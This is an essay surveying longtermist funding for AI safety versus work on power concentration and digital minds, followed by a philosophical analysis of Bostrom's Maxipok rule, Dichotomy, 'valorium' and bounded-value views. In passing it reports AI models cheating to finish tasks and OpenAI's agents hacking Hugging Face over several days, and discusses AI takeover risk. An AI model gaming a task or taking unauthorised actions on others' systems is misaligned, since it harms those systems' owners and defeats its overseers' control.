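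Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to start more AI safety organisations through *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders with rewards for anyone who refers a successful one. The call draws on the example of certification authorities and incident investigators in aviation, trial regulators in medicine, and independent auditors in finance. Some institutions of this kind would also make it harder for a small group to misuse AI to take power. But the call is for "ambitious AI safety initiatives", so a founder who wanted to work on the rights of digital minds or the division of resources in space would have to argue that the project fell within its scope.

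These figures allow a rough check of MacAskill's ratio. A billion dollars is about 240 times Forethought's basic budget. But other groups also study power concentration, and Forethought studies other topics too. AI safety also has funders other than Coefficient, and some of Coefficient's grants serve both purposes. For example, Hutchinson pointed out that good protection for whistleblowers at AI companies would help expose a planned coup as well as a dangerous model. A participant in the debate week had guessed that 1% to 5% of the effort on AI went to questions beyond avoiding extinction, and that the right share might be 5% to 20%. The first guess implies a current ratio of between roughly 20 to one and 100 to one. This agrees fairly well with MacAskill's ratio, but both are guesses by people in the same small community.

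Flourishing work may have grown proportionally faster than AI safety, because it had almost no dedicated funding before 2024. But the gap in dollars has widened. Coefficient expects to increase its annual AI safety commitments by about $650 million between 2025 and 2026. That increase is over a hundred times the larger of the two budgets Forethought set for 2026.

Money may also lag behind opinion for practical reasons. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its growth, and a donor can give large sums only where organisations exist to spend them. The newer areas have few such organisations, unlike AI safety. Low spending is therefore weak evidence that funders have considered these areas and rejected them.

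### Expected giving from AI companies' shares

The balance could change if the people who own shares in AI companies give away much of their new wealth. Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes report that roughly $300 billion could flow into philanthropy over the next several years. Total charitable giving in the United States was a record $617.2 billion in 2025. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026) that he expected about $40 billion a year, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Semafor (2026) put the share that might reach effective altruism in the tens of billions.

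Berger's $40 billion is a model's estimate, and nobody has pledged it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, explained that the figure depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock-market listings. She added that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies would come to depend on those companies' valuations. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 met one of Berger's two conditions. A listing makes it easier for founders and employees to sell their shares, but it does not oblige them to donate any of the proceeds, or to choose a longtermist cause if they do.

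Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge 80% of Wealth to Philanthropy* (2026), a local briefing from January that is not a strong source. Each was worth about $3.7 billion at the time, so the pledge comes to roughly $21 billion in total. The briefing describes it as Dario Amodei's response to the inequality that AI is making worse, which suggests that the money could go to many causes.

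The early donations support this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to match $250,000 in donations to groups working against factory farming, and donors claimed all of it in less than two days. His campaign raised $2.3 million in total, Fortune reported, and he also organised dinners on the subject for staff at AI companies, including OpenAI. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. That is about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

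Still, even a small share would transform the newer field. One per cent of $40 billion is $400 million a year, nearly a hundred times Forethought's basic budget. It is doubtful whether a field with so few organisations could spend that much money well. In a July discussion, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich considered whether there were enough capable people to absorb such sums, and what giving on this scale would mean for democracy.

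Coefficient Giving wants to spend quickly because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money now worth more to them than money in two years. It also wants the field to grow before the new donors arrive. Forethought's October podcast on philanthropy discussed saving some money to buy AI labour during an intelligence explosion. The two plans are partly compatible, because someone has to decide what that labour should work on, and people who have already studied the questions would decide better.

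The case for waiting is stronger in some areas of flourishing work than in others. AI systems might one day do most of the research on how to divide resources in space, but they cannot prevent a coup that has already happened. Some grantmakers reject the wider agenda and fund only work that might delay or avert unaligned superintelligence. They think money saved for later is useful only if humans still control it.

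### Changes in the world and changes in mood

Hutchinson was unsure how far to follow the trend, so she looked for explanations of it. She distinguished changes in the world, which might give longtermists good reason to revise their priorities, from social causes, which could change people's minds without giving them good reason to do so.

Alignment looks more promising to her than it once did. Ten years ago, it seemed plausible that AI would be unable to understand human goals at all. Today's models can work out what a person wants from a short, vague request, partly because they learn human concepts from their training text. When their goals differ from ours, the difference is often easy to understand, as when a model cheats to finish a task. More people also work on alignment now, so an additional person may achieve less.

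This is a reason to worry less about entirely alien goals, but a much weaker reason to stop worrying about AI takeover, because a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else. Two months after she wrote, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, over several days. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of its outside investigators. Longtermists who had moved to other problems because alignment was going well had reason to reconsider, although the incident does not show that alignment is as hard as people feared in 2016.

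Her next explanation is the speed of AI progress. If AI had gone from useless to superintelligent within days, nobody would have had time to plan how to seize control of it. If progress were very slow, governments could adapt. Continuous and fairly fast progress creates the most danger of human power grabs, because a few people can see what is coming and prepare while institutions fall behind. The argument is plausible, but Coefficient Giving gives faster progress as a main reason for the opposite priority, spending more on AI safety. Someone who thinks powerful AI is very close may conclude that both dangers have become more urgent, and then speed alone cannot determine how to divide effort between them.

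In May 2026 she also pointed to the US federal government, which she saw as unusually opposed to AI safety legislation and less respectful of the separation of powers than she might have expected at such a time. Weak regulation could let the heads of AI companies gather unusual power, and weak limits on the executive could let officials do the same. Unlike the difficulty of alignment, these conditions can change at an election, so they support work on power concentration most strongly if AGI arrives within the next few years.

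Others in the discussion added further reasons. Arel thought that AI safety had become about 100 times less neglected than work on the long-run trajectory, and that AI might soon take away most people's influence over the future. A commenter named Bella suggested that a dictator who relied on AI to stay in power might give it more and more control, which would make an AI takeover easier or sooner. On that view, someone could move from technical safety to work on power concentration and still be trying mainly to prevent an AI takeover.

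The first social cause Hutchinson gives is recent events at AI companies. OpenAI and DeepMind had once talked mostly about keeping the world safe. The upheaval on OpenAI's board made it hard to ignore that some leading figures wanted power, though an attentive observer should have expected this all along. US politics had also become more divided, so protecting democracy felt more urgent.

Coalitions also matter, because as AI became a mainstream subject, longtermists began working with many people who do not think about the distant future. These allies generally find dictatorship more plausible than extinction, which gives longtermists an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to talk about dictatorship more. One reply suggested that this could explain the whole shift. Popular appeal can make work on power concentration more likely to succeed, so longtermists can reasonably count it towards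 the problem's tractability. They should not also count it towards the problem's scale, because it is not evidence that power concentration threatens more of the future's value.

New arguments explain less of the shift than one might expect. A commenter, Rafael Ruiz, proposed that people had come to see how much value a surviving civilisation might fail to achieve. Hutchinson replied that this idea was old, recalling that the researcher Ben Garfinkel had suggested in the late 2010s that the gap between an ordinary future and the best one might be much larger than the gap between an ordinary future and none. People who already knew that argument had no new reason to move, whereas new evidence about how hard alignment is would give everyone a reason. But MacAskill's essays developed the idea at much greater length, and could reasonably have persuaded people whom a shorter version had not.

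Hutchinson herself came to give somewhat more priority to risks that would not kill everyone, though she still suspected that few effects short of extinction would last over the very long run. She was nervous that she was making this change partly by deferring to the "general zeitgeist" without fully understanding the reasoning behind it.

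## The Maxipok principle and the all-or-nothing view of the future

The shift towards flourishing is based partly on an argument against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule to "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning one without existential catastrophe. A donor who follows this rule ranks projects by how much they lower existential risk and gives no extra credit for making a surviving civilisation better.

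Bostrom put the point more strongly in some works than in others. In *Astronomical Waste* he wrote that, for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". In 2013 he presented Maxipok more modestly, as a useful rule of thumb and at best a prima facie suggestion. A single counterexample would not refute this version as it would a universal principle, because a rule of thumb can be worth following even if it has many exceptions.

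Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013) repeats the objection from his thesis that Bostrom's argument supports lasting trajectory changes in general, not only the prevention of catastrophe. Beckstead sent the post to Bostrom before publishing it.

Bostrom replied by e-mail, and Beckstead published the reply under his post. Bostrom pointed out that permanent lock-in to a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok covers many bad trajectories. He added that the concept is most useful if the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Extinction fits that picture, and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. He conceded that in some scenarios global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously and change the long-term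 outcome by degrees. Beckstead concluded that Bostrom's argument alone does not justify putting existential risk first unless one is highly confident that survivors would end up near the best outcome.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) named Bostrom's condition Dichotomy and rejected it. Their fuller paper, *Beyond Existential Risk*, begins by dividing the good an action does into two parts.

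Let b be a baseline action, in which someone simply wastes the time or money they control, and let x be an action they might take instead. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. With the value of a catastrophe set at zero, x has an expected value of P_x K_x and the baseline has P_b K_b. The gain from choosing x is the difference:

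gain = P_x K_x − P_b K_b = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

Multiplying out the brackets gives P_x K_b and −P_x K_b, which cancel. The term (P_x − P_b)K_b is the action's existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The term P_x(K_x − K_b) is the action's trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

Reducing the risk of extinction can conflict with improving the future in other ways. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a time when advanced bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. In this scenario, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and tighten authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation at every later time by 5%.

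| | Without a world government | With a world government |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of avoiding extinction | 0.99 | 1 |
| Value of the future if humanity survives | 1 | 0.95 |
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05, so the total is −0.04. Someone who follows Maxipok would still choose the world government, because the rule counts only catastrophes and a 5% loss is not drastic enough to be one. With the same permanent loss, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

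The conflict depends on how the loss comes about. Suppose instead that the government would probably do no lasting harm, but had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroyed nearly all the value of the future. The expected loss would be the same, but it would come from the risk of an existential catastrophe. A follower of Maxipok would compare a 1% risk with a 5% risk and reject the government. So Maxipok gives the wrong answer in the original case only because the permanent loss is moderate, and according to Dichotomy, such losses hardly ever occur.

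### What Dichotomy requires

Under Dichotomy, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with almost no value and one with a very high value, and nothing we do can put the future outside them. *Beyond Existential Risk* measures value by the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the universe, so anything that would happen elsewhere regardless of us doesn't count.

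The paper also states Maxipok precisely enough to test, as the claim that in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the largest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%. This claim resembles Greaves and MacAskill's definition of strong longtermism, with existential impact in place of effects on the far future.

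Dichotomy supports this version of Maxipok given two assumptions, which the paper calls fairly innocuous and does not challenge. The first is that we can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe, and the second is that any difference we make within a cluster is tiny compared with the gap between the clusters. If the good futures differ from one another by at most one ten-thousandth of their value, and the most effective action available cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, then existential impact can reach about 0.01, while trajectory impact cannot exceed 0.0001 in either direction. Any action with at least 90% of the best possible total impact must then have at least 88% of the best possible existential impact, because trajectory impact is too small to make up a bigger shortfall.

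These assumptions are more demanding than they look. Trajectory impact has to be small compared with the change we can make to the risk, which for most people and organisations is already very small. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or one part in 100,000. Spending the same amount on something else would do more good if it made every good future better by one part in 50,000, even though a graph of the possible futures would still show two sharp peaks. A defender of Maxipok therefore needs reason to think either that the clusters are extremely narrow or that nobody can move the future within them.

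Dichotomy also seems implausible at first sight. A dictator with a permanent global regime might want to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between, and the value of the future would vary accordingly. But MacAskill and Assadi take three defences seriously. The first is that surviving societies would converge on a near-best form. The second is that value has a ceiling low enough to reach easily. Both bear on whether survivors would reach a near-best future on their own. The third is that the best things a civilisation could produce are so much better than everything else that only futures full of them have much value.

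### How good the best uses of resources might be

MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium would be whatever physical process generates the most pleasure per joule. Suppose that valorium is thousands of times as valuable per joule as anything else people are likely to make. A civilisation that fills its galaxies with pleasant towns, art and sport would then achieve less than a thousandth as much value as one that fills them with valorium. Its future would be close to worthless by comparison, even though everyone in it would be happy.

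*Beyond Existential Risk* calls this hypothesis Extremity of the Best. It is true if ordinary good uses of resources are, on average, less than a thousandth as efficient as the very best uses, where efficiency means moral value per unit of resources. The very best uses are those at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient way future people might use resources. Ordinary good uses are those with positive value that are less than 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile, when all possible future uses are ranked by efficiency and weighted by probability.

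To assess the hypothesis, we have to compare the best uses of resources with the likely ones, because people choose how to use resources. The paper therefore rejects the argument that the hypothesis is true because almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Almost every possible arrangement of matter also fails to be a working car, but General Motors still makes cars because it arranges matter for that purpose.

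We can conclude little about the likely uses from general considerations. Some would have negative value, which rules out several standard heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are relatively common. Physics limits how much computation a joule can support, and so perhaps how much experience. Some people will deliberately try to produce as much good as possible, which makes the highest values more probable.

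Even a heavy-tailed distribution might not reach the threshold. In a log-normal distribution, where the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, the 99.9th percentile is about 22 times the median if the standard deviation is 1 on the natural-log scale, and more than 10,000 times the median if it is 3. Nobody knows which spread is closer to the truth.

The evidence from human experience is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that love brought him ecstasy so great that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. If five seconds were worth ten years, each of those seconds would be more than 60 million times as good as a second of ordinary life. But neither man was measuring anything, and people tend to exaggerate when they describe ecstasy.

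Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to quantify such reports. They asked 97 adults to compare the most intense pleasure they could remember with the second most intense, and to do the same for pain. More than half said that the most intense was at least twice as intense as the next. A large gap at the top suggests a wide range overall, because if the range were narrow, a person's two most intense experiences would usually be close in intensity. The hypothesis requires a range of at least 100 to one, which seven successive doublings would exceed. Over 85% of respondents also described a bigger gap than their own scores on a 0-to-10 scale implied, so ordinary happiness surveys may compress the extremes.

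Gómez-Emilsson and Percy called the support for the hypothesis tentative, and discussed three general facts that favour it and six that count against it. A small survey of memories cannot show that one feeling was twice as strong as another. The study also came partly from the Qualia Research Institute, which argues for a long-tailed scale. Its *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* bases that argument on descriptions of extreme states, the way designers of pain scales describe them, and a pilot study of people's three best and three worst experiences. Even if the most intense human pleasures were a hundred times as strong as the mildest, that range would still be smaller than a thousandfold gap between the best uses of resources and the average ordinary good one.

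The Weber-Fechner laws of psychophysics suggest the opposite. Under these laws, the felt intensity of light, sound or weight grows roughly with the logarithm of its physical intensity, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount of sensation. If pleasure works similarly, as some research suggests, the returns from putting more resources into an experience diminish rapidly. But the laws may apply only within one kind of experience. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, while holding either is many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream. If kinds of experience differ that much, valorium could still exist.

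*Beyond Existential Risk* also presents readers with a choice about their own lives. The first option is a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences they have had. The second is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years of no net value. A reader who judges by expected wellbeing and prefers the first option must think the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as the best they have had.

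A dislike of gambling could explain that preference, so a variant replaces the gamble with three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral years. Preferring the certain ten years to this implies a ratio below about 1,200. According to the paper, the ten years are better in both cases, or the answer is at least unclear.

These intuitions come from humans, whom evolution shaped to reproduce rather than to be happy. It is much easier to cause a person terrible pain than rapture, probably because an animal can lose everything within minutes but cannot gain anything comparable as quickly. Other kinds of minds might feel joys as good as our worst pains are bad. The question is even harder under other theories of value. If satisfying preferences is what matters, answering it requires comparing the strength of desires in very different beings. If appreciating beauty is good in itself,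 it is unclear how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than ordinary enjoyment of a sunset.

MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the hypothesis, writing that it "isn't obviously wrong, but we wouldn't bet on it". That seems the right attitude, but someone who gives the hypothesis a 30% chance cannot ignore it. The case against Dichotomy therefore needs an argument that works even if valorium exists.

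### Resources divided among groups

MacAskill and Assadi find such an argument in the possibility that groups with different values will control different parts of the future. Suppose that valorium is a thousand times as valuable as everything else, and that the groups who want to produce it hold a share s of all resources. As a fraction of the best possible future, the value of the actual one is

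s + (1 − s)/1000

which is almost exactly s. If those groups hold 30% of the resources, the future achieves about 30% of what it could, and if they hold 60%, it achieves about 60%. Each unit of resources is nearly all-or-nothing, but the future as a whole can fall anywhere in between. The same is true of a single person, who might spend a tenth of a fortune on what is truly good and the rest on personal pleasures or mistaken ideals.

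People could also raise the share slightly by giving better moral views a little more representation when space is settled. This wouldn't prevent anything drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe. If valorium's producers would otherwise hold 30%, raising their share to 31% adds about 0.01 to the value of a surviving future. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds about 0.003, because the future it saves has only 30% of the possible value.

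A person can believe in valorium and accept this. In the online discussion of the essay, one reader thought it very likely that the optimal use of resources is far better than most other likely uses. The reader still said that most of the future's value would depend on what share of resources people use optimally and whether humanity ever goes through a comprehensive process of reflection.

The argument holds only if the division lasts, which is part of the wider question of whether changes short of catastrophe can persist. It also depends on more than one set of values having influence. If a single government or AI system takes everything and puts all of it to one use, the future is again worth nearly everything or nearly nothing.

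Another commenter suspected that division might even support Dichotomy. With a vast number of groups, good and bad choices would average out, so all surviving futures would have about the same total value, and the main task would be to avoid extinction before the groups separated. The choices do average out if the groups make them independently. Suppose each of n equal groups has a 30% chance of producing valorium. The share that does so averages 30%, with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/n). For four groups, that is 23 percentage points, so the total could vary widely. For 10,000 groups, it is less than half a percentage point, and more than 95% of surviving futures fall between 29% and 31%.

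However, groups that descend from one civilisation would not choose independently. They would inherit laws, moral ideas and probably AI systems from a common source, and changing that source before they separated could alter the 30% chance for all of them at once. The futures would still cluster tightly around one value, but early decisions would help to determine it. The precise form of Dichotomy excludes this because, under it, no action can move outcomes away from the two clusters. The commenter's point is stronger against efforts to improve one small group among thousands.

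### Uncertainty about which theory is right

MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument starts from uncertainty about how value is distributed across possible futures. For example, someone might give a 50% chance to a theory on which half of futures are worthless and half are near-best, and a 50% chance to a theory on which value is spread evenly between those extremes. Averaging the two puts a quarter of the probability near zero, a quarter near the best, and half across the whole range, so the average is not dichotomous even though one of the theories is.

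High confidence in Dichotomy is not enough to justify ignoring trajectory impact. Suppose a person is 80% confident in Dichotomy and knows of a reform that would make the future 5% better if Dichotomy is false and have no effect if it is true. If the future is worth about the same either way, the reform's expected trajectory impact is 20% of 5%, or 1% of the future's value. That is roughly as much as the gain from reducing existential risk by one percentage point.

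*Beyond Existential Risk* concedes that the averaging argument can fail because theories may disagree about how much is at stake. Suppose the best futures are worth 1,000 units on the dichotomous theory and one unit on its rival. For someone with 20% credence in the dichotomous theory and 80% in the rival, the dichotomous theory contributes 200 units to the expected value of the best futures, and the rival contributes 0.8. That person should act almost as if Dichotomy were true.

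Whether the stakes differ in this way depends on how to compare units of value between moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed method. One method treats the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes as the same size on every theory, which prevents any theory from gaining weight just by having a very high best outcome. Another instead equalizes some everyday difference, such as whether you stubbed your toe today. Under the second method, a theory on which the best outcomes are vastly better than ordinary ones gives those outcomes far more value than other theories do, so Extremity of the Best may be true in expectation even if it is probably false.

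The paper's reply is that this method leads to fanaticism, in which the most extreme theory always dominates. Anyone who lets a thousandfold theory dominate must also consider a theory with a gap of 100,000, and another with a gap of ten billion. The 100,000-fold theory will dominate the thousandfold one unless a person is at least a hundred times more confident in the latter, and nobody has evidence good enough for that. The expected value of the best use of resources then grows without limit, like the expected payoff of the St Petersburg game, a bet in which ever larger prizes have ever smaller probabilities.

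This reply is awkward for strong longtermists, because their case may also depend on small chances of enormous value. If they reject the comparison as fanatical, they have to explain why the same objection doesn't undermine longtermism. The argument about how resources are divided is stronger, because even if the most extreme theory dominates the calculation, the value of the future still depends on what share of resources goes to the best uses.

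### Maxipok as a working rule

One commenter accepted part of this case but objected to calling Maxipok false. The commenter argued that a heuristic cannot be false, and that people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics. On this view, the precise version is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, which he might not have endorsed, and a case like the world government shows only that the rule sometimes fails. Before giving up the rule, the commenter would want practical guidance for finding better options and an argument that pursuing them would do more good in expectation.

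Bostrom had made a related point in his e-mail to Beckstead. He wrote that one can keep weakening a principle to make it more likely to be correct, until it amounts to "maximize expected good" and the philosopher can rest, "having achieved perfect sterility". *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes a more definite replacement, under which longtermists should avoid bad lock-ins, improve any that occur, and look for "grand challenges", events around which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. But few people could say whether a treaty on space resources meets that threshold.

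Maxipok is not easy to apply either. A reader of MacAskill and Assadi's newsletter version asked how anyone could follow the rule without knowing whether it is safer to slow AI development or to continue in the hope of solving alignment first. Maxipok may at least be easier for rival governments to agree on, since it does not seem to commit them to a particular future.

The commenter who defended Maxipok as a heuristic also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. On this view, most lock-ins that would predictably lead away from the best futures would make the world less than 10% as good as it would have been without them. Such lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so a follower of Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that does not.

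How well this defends Maxipok depends partly on how "existential catastrophe" is defined. Greaves surveys four broad approaches in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. If the term covers any lock-in that eliminates 90% of the future's value, then work against permanent dictatorship reduces existential risk, and work on the rights of digital minds might too. Much of Forethought's agenda would then be compatible with Maxipok, and the disagreement with Bostrom would be largely about terminology.

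The commenter offered the 90% figure as an intuition, and it needs an argument. It would make sense if a great future required many separate things to go right, so that most permanent mistakes were ruinous, or if valorium existed and most lock-ins prevented anyone from producing it. But some lock-ins would only change how much each group holds. A settlement that cut the share held by valorium's producers from 50% to 40% would reduce the future's value by a fifth, far more than the loss in the world-government case and far less than the loss in a catastrophe.

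Maxipok therefore fails as a universal principle if groups can divide the future in lasting and variable proportions. It is still a sensible working rule for someone whose skills suit preventing pandemics and who knows of no comparable way to improve the future. But it would serve people drafting a world constitution or dividing up resources in space poorly. If they asked only whether each clause risked a catastrophe, they would overlook the 5% losses they are better placed than anyone else to prevent.

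## Whether survivors would reach a near-best future on their own

Bostrom suggested to Beckstead that most sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. If so, longtermists can concentrate on survival and leave the rest to the survivors. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt Bostrom's suggestion in two Forethought papers from 2025. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, and *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people may well fail to steer into that range, even with superintelligent advice.

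Their scale gives extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A near-best future, or eutopia, has a value of at least 0.9, and a "mostly-great" future at least 0.5. Values between 0 and 1 are defined by gambles, so a future has a value of 0.3 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

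This makes the claim stronger than it sounds. Anyone who accepts it should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that someone could think the gamble better and still think it wrong to impose the risk on everyone else.

### Easygoing and fussy moral views

One of those wonderful futures is their "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are very happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

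On an "easygoing" moral view, common-sense utopia and many other futures are at least mostly great, while on a "fussy" view, nearly all futures fall far short. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this precise by supposing that humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those may be. A view is fussy if a mostly-great future would then be very unlikely by its standards (less than 1% likely, for example).

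Total utilitarianism, on which the value of a future is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is a fussy view. We could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Even a society that settled all of these galaxies could miss most of the value by using them inefficiently.

People who care less about size can be fussy for other reasons. The citizens of common-sense utopia might own digital minds that suffer very little but have much worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds instead had full voting rights, they could multiply quickly, outvote humans and decide nearly everything, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

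Disagreement about wellbeing creates a similar problem. Today, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who also values knowledge and friendship can agree to cure diseases and reduce poverty. Once engineers can design new kinds of minds, the two will want different things. The first would consider a galaxy of blissful minds that know nothing and love nobody close to ideal, while the second would think it nearly worthless.

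The inhabitants of such a future might not notice anything wrong. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims did not see these practices as wrong. Many present-day worldviews also imply that the modern world is failing badly. An environmentalist can point to the loss of species, a socialist to extreme inequality and an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year. They can't all be right about what matters most, but they all think that the world has lost a large part of its possible value despite becoming much richer.

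### How moral errors multiply

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a single serious error could make a future lose most of its value. They suggest that this value may be the product of many factors rather than their sum, so doing very badly on one factor would make the whole product small.

On the same model, errors that are less serious individually can do great damage together. Suppose the value of the future depends on how society answers five questions: how to treat digital minds, how many people there should be, what makes a life go well, who gets the resources in space, and how varied lives should be. Suppose also that each wrong answer halves that value. The table shows the probability of each number of errors if society has either a 50% or an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others.

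| Wrong answers | Value of the future | Probability at 50% | Probability at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 41% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 20% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 31% | 5% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3% | 0.03% |

If society has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, each question multiplies the expected value of the future by 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5. The expected value is then 0.75^5, or about 24% of the maximum, and the chance of a mostly-great future is 19%. If the chance of answering each question correctly is 80%, the expected value is 0.9^5, or 59%, and the chance of a mostly-great future is 74%.

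Forethought's own model gives a bleaker result. It scores a future by multiplying five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. The best future in a thousand scores just 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures score at least half that.

The result therefore depends heavily on the inputs, which nobody has measured. If society has even odds of getting each question right, and each wrong answer halves the value, it takes eight questions to bring the expected value down to 10%. The result also depends on the questions being independent. If the same good or bad judgment settled all five, so that society got them all right or all wrong, even odds would give an expected value of 52%. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that reasons carefully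 about digital minds will probably reason carefully about population as well.

The case for multiplying is mostly an analogy. A person with good health, close friends and a comfortable income who suffers from severe depression may have a life closer to the median than to the best. Societies might work the same way, and a future full of happy, free clones does seem to lack something important. But if the values were added instead, with each question governing a separate fifth of the total, a wrong answer that halved its part would reduce the total by only 10%. The model explains how a wonderful-looking future could be far from the best, but it cannot show that most futures are far from the best.

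### Bounded value

The usual way to defend an easygoing view is to say that value has a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the formula

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

where v₁ to vₙ are the wellbeing of each person who ever lives, and f is a function that always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a fixed limit. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is one such function. It climbs steeply at first and then flattens out just below 1.

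If the total wellbeing in common-sense utopia counts as one unit, that utopia has a value of tanh(1), or 0.76. A future with twice as much wellbeing has a value of 0.96. A civilisation spanning all of the roughly 10^22 reachable stars would still have a value of less than 1, although under total utilitarianism it could be 10^22 times as good as common-sense utopia. If value has a low upper bound, a very wide range of happy futures is therefore near-best.

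A ceiling on value fits most people's intuitions. MacAskill and Assadi can't think of any future so good that they would intuitively trade a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A ceiling also prevents tiny chances of enormous value from dominating every decision. But it has to lie within a fairly small range. If it is too high, most futures will fall far below it. If the world has nearly reached it already, a long future can add little value, and the longtermist case for preventing extinction disappears.

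Because the formula adds up wellbeing across the whole universe, it also has the odd consequence that how much good we can do depends on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere. We would need to know how happy ancient societies were, or how distant aliens are faring, before deciding what to do today. Most philosophers who discuss the problem want to keep some form of separability, the principle that lives we cannot affect should make no difference to our choices.

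Large background populations create a further difficulty. If the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity could only ever move total wellbeing along a tiny stretch of the curve. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so doubling the good we do would roughly double the value we add. In practice, the view would then be about as fussy as total utilitarianism.

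A defender of the ceiling could apply it only to the difference humanity makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that this can rank an option above another that gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value in the universe. They also ask how such a view would combine good and bad things.

If a theory of value counts good and bad things separately, with a ceiling for the good and an equally distant floor for the bad, even a tiny proportion of bad things can greatly reduce the future's value. Suppose a civilisation spans 10^22 stars and one part in 10^22 of it is bad. That amounts to a star system of misery, which is enough to take the total for bad things more than halfway to its floor. Since good things can add at most 1, the future scores below 0.5.

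Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this problem and produces a truly easygoing view. But it also implies that a future with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them, would be worth no more than extinction, and that adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future a eutopia.

It is also hard to believe that there is a limit to how bad a future can be. A future with ten times as many beings in excruciating pain as would fill a solar system seems about ten times as bad as one with a single solar system of them. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, the worst feasible future could be more than 10^22 times as bad as common-sense utopia is good. Any chance of that future above one in 10^22 would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so defending Maxipok by appealing to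 bounded value would give a reason to prefer extinction.

These objections make easygoing views harder to accept but do not refute them. Linear views, on which value grows in proportion to resources, also have strange implications. On such a view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider only views on which any two prospects can be compared, and MacAskill concedes in his collected edition of the series that most people probably do not have a ranking that complete.

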